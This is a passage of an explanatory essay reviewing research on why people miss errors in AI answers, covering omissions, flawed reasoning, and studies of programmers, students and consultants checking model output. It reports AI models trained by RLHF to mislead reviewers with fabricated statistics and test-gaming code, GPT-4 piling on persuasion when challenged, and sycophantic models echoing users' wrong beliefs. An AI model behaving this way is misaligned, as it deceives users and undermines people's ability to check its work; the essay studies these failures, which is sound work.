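An answer with every possible caveat would be of little use. Asgari and colleagues point out that a summary has to leave out some information, and that the right amount depends on the context and the reader. Of the 1,712 omissions their doctors marked, 1,426 were minor. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of AI-drafted replies in which unnecessary details, as well as errors, gave physicians more editing to do. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that general statements can make science easier to understand, provided the evidence supports them.

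Leaving out the same caveat can be an error in one case and good editing in another. In the loan example, the 5% fee is more than the £400 the borrower saves by repaying, so leaving it out makes the advice bad. If the fee were 0.5%, or £50, "Repay the loan today" would be sound advice, though a careful adviser would still mention the fee. The answer could be worded identically in both cases, so the borrower couldn't tell from the text alone whether it contained an error.

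## When does wrong reasoning pass for right?

Unlike a missing caveat, flawed reasoning is often visible in the answer, but a reader can check every line and still miss the error. People seem to accept flawed reasoning much less often when they can work out the answer themselves. In one experiment, engineering students accepted 8% of wrong solutions to basic physics problems. In another, people who had three minutes to check an answer about a long text accepted up to 70% of the wrong ones.

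### Correct arithmetic, wrong method

Suppose someone puts £10,000 into a fund that rises 60% in the first year and falls 50% in the second, then asks an AI assistant how the investment has done.

| Line in the answer | Result of checking that line alone |
|---|---|
| "The fund rose 60% in the first year and fell 50% in the second." | The fund's records confirm both figures. |
| "That is an average of 5% a year." | (60 − 50) ÷ 2 = 5 |
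| "At 5% a year for two years, £10,000 grows to £11,025." | 10,000 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 11,025 |
| "So you have made a profit of £1,025." | 11,025 − 10,000 = 1,025 |

In fact the investor has lost £2,000. The £10,000 grew to £16,000 in the first year, then fell by 50% to £8,000. The answer uses the average of the two percentages as a growth rate, although the fall applied to a larger sum than the rise did. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator won't reveal the mistake, because it lies in the decision, between the second and third lines, to use the average that way.

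Checking a fact usually takes one comparison, such as comparing the 60% with the fund's records. To check the whole argument, the investor has to confirm the figures, redo the arithmetic and check that each line follows from the ones before it. The investor can't look up that last point, so they must either know that averaging the percentages is the wrong method or solve the problem another way and compare the results. Solving it another way is quick here because it takes only two multiplications.

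In many arguments, a reader can confirm every stated fact and still not know whether the conclusion is right. An answer might correctly report that sales rose after an advertising campaign, then conclude that the campaign caused the rise. Another might apply the results of a drug trial in adults to a child without mentioning the assumption that children respond in the same way.

### Programmers who could run the code

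Computer code is unusually easy to check because readers can run it, but programmers in an early experiment still overlooked many wrong answers. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found errors in 52% of the answers.

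Most of these errors were easy to overlook. Conceptual errors, such as misunderstanding the question, appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers, and factual errors in 36%. Among the errors in code, 48% were faulty logic and only 2% were faulty syntax, the programming equivalent of bad grammar. One programmer asked why a web page wasn't showing its file upload option. ChatGPT suggested ways to set the file's path and find the file on the computer, which might have helped with a different problem. The human answer on Stack Overflow was to add an identifier to the upload field.

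The researchers then gave 12 programmers, nearly all students, 20 minutes to rate ChatGPT's answers and human answers to as many as eight questions. ChatGPT had gotten five of the eight wrong. Participants could search the web, though not Stack Overflow, and all tested code from at least one answer. They still failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time.

That percentage is only a rough guide. Participants rated 56 ChatGPT answers, some of them correct, but 39.34% can't be a simple share of fewer than 61 answers. It may be an average across participants or include ratings of human answers.

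Kabir and colleagues report that participants often overlooked errors when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation, but they give no separate miss rate for those answers. Half of the 12 participants blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between overlooking errors and how familiar people said they were with the topic. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link. Seven participants said ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable solutions had led them to believe a wrong answer.

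GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the 52% figure doesn't show how often current models make programming errors. The miss rate may also have changed, because newer models make different mistakes.

### Physics students who caught nearly all the errors

Students at Duke University did much better with a newer model. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics problems, each with GPT-5.1's chosen option and a short justification. The students said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

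| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

In total, students wrongly accepted 7.9% of the incorrect solutions (6 of 76 judgments) and wrongly rejected 21.1% of the correct ones (16 of 76). They were therefore better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, though one passage in the paper has this reversed. The totals give a d′ of about 2.2, compared with 0.39 for the medical trainees who judged ChatGPT's exam answers.

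Several differences could explain why these students missed so much less than the programmers did:

- **They knew the concepts.** Only students who had taken or were taking a relevant course could take part, and the problems came from standard tests of introductory physics.
- **They could solve the problems themselves.** Each problem had one correct option, so a student who worked it out only had to compare two letters. Students could reject a wrong solution without finding the faulty step.
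- **The solutions were short.** ChatGPT's answers in the programming study averaged 266 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and many included code.
- **They had reason to be suspicious.** Both studies asked people to judge correctness, but the Duke survey first asked students how confident they were in detecting AI hallucinations. That may also help explain why they rejected a fifth of the correct solutions.

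The Duke result also rests on only two faulty solutions. Students rejected one of the correct solutions three times as often as the other, so the choice of problem matters. Students might have accepted a third faulty solution far more often.

Asking GPT-5.1 again often would not have helped an unsure student. Before the survey, the researchers gave the model each of 46 physics questions 100 times. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option every time. Both faulty solutions in the survey came from questions on which it had chosen the same wrong option in most attempts.

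Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgments overall (a correlation of −0.36). This may not mean they were worse at catching errors, because the total also counts judgments of correct solutions. The study had only 38 students and four problems, so the link needs testing again.

### Explanations make wrong answers more acceptable

People often ask an AI system questions they can't answer themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recreated that situation with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

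For each question, participants saw a response from an AI system called Theta, which the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, links to sources or both. When there were no sources, people agreed with Theta this often:

| Theta's answer | Answer only | Answer with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
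| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |

Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. People agreed with 82.8% of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation and 78.2% when they didn't, so most of that agreement had another cause. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so many participants probably found the wrong answer more plausible from the start.

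The explanations had a larger effect on whether people wanted to ask more. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. A bad argument can therefore win over a few extra people and also satisfy others who might otherwise have asked a question that exposed the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

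People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations, and about 73% of those with no explanation. Nineteen participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. Most participants still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, whereas most readers flagged the contradictions when Park and colleagues asked them directly about errors.

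The effect of the contradictions is uncertain because the researchers didn't plant them. They compared three questions with nine others, and people may have found the wrong answers to those three less plausible for some other reason.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation and from 82.8% to 76.9% when there was one. Agreement fell even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

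### Does the explanation have to make sense?

An explanation can also be consistent and still fail to support the answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether people notice this. They had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict on the headline and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and another also saw short explanations written by GPT-3.

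When the system wrongly called a false headline true, people's belief in it rose by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation raised their belief by another 0.32 points.

The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was correct. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes a false headline that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation was that the headline was true because Planned Parenthood had announced a bus tour with a different name. Even if that tour was real, it would not show that the event in the headline existed.

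People believed false headlines less when the supporting explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. So at least some readers seem to respond to whether an argument supports its conclusion. When the system wrongly called a true headline false, belief did not differ significantly between valid and invalid explanations.

This is limited evidence that people can spot bad logic. The experiment used 28 headlines, each with one misleading explanation, and roughly half of the headlines were false. The main finding about logic therefore depends on about 14 explanations, and the headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe anyway. The ratings measured belief, so a lower one doesn't show that the reader identified the flaw.

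People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a misleading explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one possible reason, but they didn't independently measure what people knew.

The researchers, too, seem to have accepted a plausible explanation for a false claim. The 2024 version also tested trivia and counted the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange. It classed GPT-3's claim that the box is matte black as honest, and its claim that the box is bright orange as deceptive. The researchers had each checked the material independently before agreeing on it. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

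### Training can remove the warning signs

Contradictions and clumsy logic give readers a chance to notice bad reasoning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI models, can remove those signs without making the answers more accurate. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second program to predict those judgments, and adjust the model so that its answers score well with that program. If people approve of a convincing wrong answer, the training rewards the model for producing more like it.

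*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

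The researchers tried two kinds of feedback on the reading task, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because the students in a pilot study had relied on tests like these. The table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

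| Task and feedback | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. When a model had been trained on judgments of similar arguments, readers were wrong about 58.5% of its answers overall, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

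Readers' comments suggest that after training, the model's arguments stayed consistent, its logical mistakes were subtler, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Before training, it had sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which readers easily caught. In one answer about academic publishing, the trained model made up statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree.

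After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read but better at passing the tests that students wrote to check them. For one problem, its program passed all of the students' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but it looked worse to the students because it often failed the first test they wrote.

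Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Readers used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

The programming result partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers rewarded programs for passing the kind of simple test that people rely on. The models were also small, with about 7 billion adjustable values each, and readers with more time might have caught more errors. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current assistants. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from further training in general.

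### Asking the AI to defend its answer

A reader who suspects a flaw can challenge the answer, but the AI may reply with a longer argument for the same conclusion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded every exchange, a total of 4,339 prompts, and sorted the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies.

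When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply apologised for "the confusion", then told the consultant that they had apparently provided no financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, so much unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

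Reports of the study give different numbers of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants, so the 72 may be only those who tried to check the answers, which would mean that most didn't try.

The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, also reports that many people never challenge a model's answer. In its account of an experiment with GPT-4, consultants who used the model for a business problem beyond its abilities did 23% worse than those who worked without it. Even participants whom the researchers had warned about wrong answers did not challenge the model's output.

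The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the persuasion study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and he doubts that the study's task had a correct answer. He argues that a student might also reasonably defend a business recommendation against a professor. Standing by an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong, so if GPT-4's recommendation was sound, it was sensible to offer more evidence when questioned. The exchanges also don't show that GPT-4's replies changed anyone's mind.

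Even a sincere defence gives people more to check, because it adds new figures and arguments. If the investor with the £10,000 asked "Are you sure about the 5%?", the assistant could truthfully confirm that the average of 60% and −50% is 5%. Asking for the balance at the end of each year would be more useful. A correct reply would give £16,000 and then £8,000, which is a loss of £2,000.

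## Why do errors that match expectations escape notice?

Readers may expect a claim to be true because it fits what they already believe, or expect the whole answer to be right because the AI usually is. Suppose an assistant reports a profit of £1,025 on a fund that lost £2,000. One investor accepts the figure because the fund seemed to be doing well, and another because the assistant has been right about everything else that week.

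### Arguments with believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows. It leads people to overlook faults in a whole argument because they already accept its conclusion, whereas in the Moses illusion they miss a single wrong word because it almost fits.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students four short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed from each. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true. Two of the arguments, slightly reworded, were:

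| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | No cigarettes are cheap. | No addictive things are cheap. |
| Second premise | Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are cheap. |
| Conclusion | So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | So some addictive things are not cigarettes. |

The first argument is valid because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. The second is invalid because its premises would be true and its conclusion false if some cigarettes were cheap but expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

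Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives the same two forms with an unbelievable conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive. The researchers ran the test three times, with these rates of acceptance:

| Experiment | Believable, valid | Believable, invalid | Unbelievable, valid | Unbelievable, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 92% | 46% | 8% |
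| Second (64 students) | 86% | 66% | 62% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 67% | 53% | 6% |

In the first experiment, when students believed the conclusion, they accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones. In the second and third, they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions less often than valid ones, but still accepted about two thirds of them. If rejecting an invalid argument counts as detecting an error, the second experiment gives a d′ (a measure of how well students told invalid arguments from valid ones) of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones.

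Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity and might accept a conclusion because the premises don't rule it out. Evidence against the second explanation comes from the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, who stressed that students should answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed. Acceptance of believable invalid arguments hardly changed.

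The students' explanations of their decisions fit selective scrutiny better, though they may have been justifying choices they had already made. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Robison and Unsworth's *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (2016), a later study with 157 participants, also found that people were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

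Park and colleagues found a partly similar pattern, in which readers reported fewer errors when they agreed with an AI's verdict. Unlike the students, however, these readers were better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones when they agreed with the conclusion. This may be because a step in a moral argument is more open to dispute than the validity of a syllogism.

### When the AI agrees with a mistaken reader

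There are few direct tests with AI answers. A good one would give people wrong answers, some matching their earlier opinion and some contradicting it, and count how often they noticed the error. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done exactly this. Such a test is also hard to design, because on a yes-or-no question a wrong answer can match only the opinion of someone who is already mistaken. That person might miss the error because they don't know the right answer, rather than because they expected the wrong one.

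In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read eight short descriptions of patients and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A synthetic voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one. People changed their choice in 45.7% of the trials when the AI disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Keeping an answer that a second source supports is sensible, so the gap alone doesn't show bias. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so they couldn't measure missed errors. But the result suggests that people would almost always keep a mistaken diagnosis if the AI agreed with it.

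In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty training programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer misconceptions, followed unhelpful advice more often and did worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference between them.

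However, the researchers designed the agreeable chatbot to be less accurate whenever a student had a misconception. This meant they compared wrong answers that agreed with the student to right answers that disagreed. The experiment had no wrong answers that disagreed, so it can't show how much of the effect came from agreement.

The closest test is slightly older and used numbers instead of text. For *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside them. The researchers calculated how much each of the two earlier numbers influenced the final one:

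| AI's estimate | Weight of the expert's first estimate | Weight of the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the expert's own | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Far from the expert's own | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when it echoed their own flawed estimate. They were also more confident, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. The researchers call this false confirmation. The weights in the first row are uncertain, because when two numbers are nearly the same it is hard to tell which one a person followed. A countdown made the experts rely on the AI more overall but weakened the link between agreement and reliance, so time pressure doesn't seem to explain the effect.

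Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong judgment that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two thirds of all the errors.

### An AI that repeats the user's opinion

Language models tend to adapt their answers to what users say they believe, which is known as sycophancy. This makes their errors match users' opinions more often than they would by chance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions, with and without a sentence stating a wrong belief. They tested each model with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The wrong belief lowered accuracy in five of the six set-ups, by up to 5.2 percentage points. Uncertain answers were especially easy to sway. With reasoning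 on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its "uncertain" answers to the user's wrong one.

A friendly manner can make the problem worse. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to sound warmer were about 40% more likely to reinforce users' incorrect beliefs.

Sycophancy can produce more errors that match users' expectations without lowering a model's overall accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people ask a yes-or-no question and 100 of them believe the wrong answer. One AI ignores their opinions and is wrong 10% of the time. Another repeats the user's opinion one time in five and otherwise answers like the first.

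| Wrong answers | AI that ignores opinions | AI that repeats them one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Match the user's belief | 10 | 28 |
| Contradict the user's belief | 90 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Both AIs are right 90% of the time, because the second also picks up correct opinions from its users. But the second AI gives nearly three times as many wrong answers that its users already believe as the first does.

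An agreeable AI can even mislead people without making a false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who has a hypothesis, h\*, and asks an AI for more evidence. An unbiased AI would draw its examples, d, from the true process, p(d | truth). A sycophantic one draws them from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if the user were right. A user who doesn't know this will update by Bayes' rule as if the examples were independent evidence:

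p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

When users see examples that fit their own guesses, their average belief across many users stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user becomes more confident in their own guess as they see more of these examples.

To test this, the researchers asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers by talking to GPT-5.1. The first set was always 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. If someone guessed "increases by 2", one version of the AI offered a set that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12, and another offered one that didn't, such as 2-8-14.

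| How the AI chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm people's guesses. The comparison with random examples is slightly uncertain because more people in that group dropped out before the end. Even so, the design shows why fact-checking wouldn't help. The set 8-10-12 does follow the rule, but the answer in effect suits the reader's guess by leaving out the example that would have disproved it.

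### Expecting the AI to be right

People can also miss an error on a question they have no opinion about, because they expect the AI to be right. They can keep expecting this even when the AI is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer 30 reasoning questions, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, advisers with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time and those with an unhelpful record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of learning which advisers to trust.

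Outside experiments, readers often get no feedback, and they count every error they overlook as a correct answer. The statistics learners in an earlier experiment reported about 15% of their chatbot's errors. At that rate, an AI that was wrong in 30% of its answers would seem to be wrong in only 4.5% (0.30 × 0.15), as long as the reader didn't mistake any correct answers for errors.

Research on visual search suggests that errors could be harder to spot when they seem rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which became known as the low-prevalence effect. When no more than 10% of images contain a target, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. This seems to happen because people need stronger evidence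 before they report a rare target and give up sooner when they haven't found one (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*).

Needing stronger evidence can be reasonable. Take a reader with a d′ of 2, about as sensitive as the physics students who judged GPT-5.1's solutions, who wants to make as few wrong judgments as possible. In the standard signal detection model, the best strategy gives these results:

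| Texts that contain an error | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | Less than 0.1% |

The reader's ability is the same in every row. As errors become rarer, a larger share of the reader's suspicions are wrong, so it makes sense to act on fewer of them. This assumes that missing an error is no worse than raising a false alarm, which is often untrue.

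People can miss one kind of target because it is rare, even if they usually find more common kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, someone who often catches wrong dates in AI answers might still miss a kind of error they have hardly ever seen.

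No published experiment seems to have varied how often AI-written text contains errors and measured how many readers miss. The effect may not carry over directly, because someone searching an X-ray for a weapon knows what to look for, while someone reading an AI answer usually wants information and may not be looking for errors at all. Readers could therefore miss even more errors, or how many they miss could depend less on how rare errors are.

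The nearest evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's programs failed visibly, and others had a silent defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, though the numbers are small and the researchers varied the order of errors, not their frequency. In interviews before the experiment, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," describing how they checked an AI's work at first and then stopped.

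### When is an answer worth checking?

Checking takes time, so leaving some answers unchecked can be the right decision. Checking pays when

error rate × cost of an error that gets through > cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example with nine figures from company accounts. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. An error that reaches the client takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to fix, so the threshold for checking is an error probability of 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%.

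| Chance that the document contains an error | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a full check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | Don't check |
| 4.5% | 27 minutes | 27 minutes | No difference |
| 10% | 60 minutes | 27 minutes | Check |

The calculation assumes that a check finds every error. If a person finds only half of them, checking prevents only half the loss, and the threshold rises to 9%. People who are bad at spotting errors therefore have less reason to look for them, unless they can find a better way to check.

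Lijo tested the argument on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received documents drafted by another AI, along with the costs above and an error rate for the drafts. When that rate was accurate, the reviewer usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything from 10% upward. In one test, Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished documents contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The false rate saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per document but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes.

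A person who had overlooked most of an AI's past errors could make the same mistake. The experiment doesn't show that people would, because it tested only one model, and the model's instructions stated the costs. People rarely know the costs that exactly, and they may keep checking from habit or stop from boredom.

The error rate is hard to know. Lijo estimates that someone would have to check about 67 documents of the same kind, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 4.5%. Answers that seemed fine but weren't checked wouldn't count toward the 67.

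### Where trusting a reliable AI goes wrong

It is often reasonable to trust a source that is nearly always right. If 1% of the documents in the example contained an error, skipping the check would save 27 minutes and lose an average of 6, so someone who missed an error would have been unlucky rather than careless.

This defence relies on an average, which can mislead when errors cluster in particular kinds of question. Suppose an AI makes errors in 3% of documents overall, safely below the 4.5% threshold, but the rate is much higher for unusual ones:

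| Kind of document | Share of the work | Error rate | Expected loss without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 6 minutes |
| Unusual | 10% | 21% | 126 minutes |
| All | 100% | 3% | 18 minutes |

A reader who checks nothing loses an average of 18 minutes per document, and one who checks everything loses 27. Checking only the unusual documents reduces the loss to about 8 minutes, because it catches most of the errors with a tenth of the work. But the reader has to recognise which documents are unusual, and a good record on routine ones doesn't help with that.

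AI errors cluster in practice. GPT-5.1 got two physics questions wrong every time, and the AI search tool that misled people choosing between SUVs had done well on easier comparisons. The Boston Consulting Group experiment included a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was beyond GPT-4's abilities. According to Lijo, consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who also had an introduction to writing prompts. Both groups with AI finished faster. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much or had little at stake, and the published data can't separate these explanations.

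Sycophancy creates a cluster of errors that is particularly hard to recognise. An AI that repeats its users' opinions makes more errors on the questions a user is wrong about, and those answers seem to that user the safest to leave unchecked.

The other weakness of an average is that some errors are more serious than others. If checking an answer takes 27 minutes, it saves time only when the error rate is above 45% for errors that take an hour to fix, 4.5% for those that take ten hours, and 0.45% for those that take a hundred. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time is therefore reliable enough to leave unchecked in the first two cases but not in the third. Errors may also harm someone other than the person who skips the check. A physician who sends an AI-drafted reply without checking it saves a few minutes, but the patient bears most of the risk.

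## Do long answers and confident wording hide errors?

The idea that long answers hide errors combines three claims: readers pay less attention to later text, they judge longer answers more favourably, and they therefore miss more of the errors near the end. The first two claims have some support, but nobody seems to have tested the third on people reading AI answers. The evidence on confident wording is more direct, because Park and colleagues varied the wording of flawed explanations and asked readers whether they saw an error.

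### Readers look more at the beginning

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used people's own webcams to estimate where they looked while reading AI answers. The 59 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini at least three questions about each. A program recorded their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second.

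On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them. With longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved on more slowly. They may therefore reread the last sentence of a short answer but barely look at the last paragraph of a long one.

Readers differed widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some hardly read the answer at all. For a steady reader, an error in the last paragraph may be no harder to spot than one in the first.

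Webcam tracking is also imprecise. Participants had to rate each answer before asking another question, so they probably read more carefully than people do at home. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone noticed errors.

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) used more precise equipment in a laboratory. They had 36 people complete ten search tasks on imitation Google pages, each with an AI Overview above ten ordinary links.

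| Part of the page | Average viewing time | Viewing time per word |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview | 27.3 seconds | 170 milliseconds |
| All ten links | 14.8 seconds | 34 milliseconds |

People spent about four times as long looking at the part of the page they could see without scrolling as at the rest, although it made up only 44% of the page. They glanced at the lower part far less often, but each glance lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts.

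People probably didn't read even the Overview in full. Reading every word at a typical 240 words a minute takes about 250 milliseconds per word.

The Overview may have got more attention partly because it answered the question directly, not only because of its position. Allawati and colleagues point to earlier research in which advertisements came first on the page, yet people looked most at the first ordinary result. Their own study compares the Overview with the links below it, so it doesn't show whether people paid more attention to the beginning of the Overview than to its end. It is more informative about checking, because people looked at the links, which might expose a false claim, for roughly half as long as they looked at the Overview. The researchers had removed the source links inside the Overview, so the study can't show how often people would have used those.

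The search-marketing industry reports a median scroll depth of 30% for AI Overviews. This is weaker evidence than the eye-tracking studies because people can scroll past a sentence without reading it, and a short Overview may need no scrolling.

People can also look at a sentence without taking it in. In *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 62 people used GPT-5.4 to help them write an announcement or a post looking for a roommate. They then answered multiple-choice questions about details in the draft they had just finished, such as times and places, and got 74.2% right. Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right. This means people had probably taken in only about two thirds of the details (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.25 ≈ 0.74).

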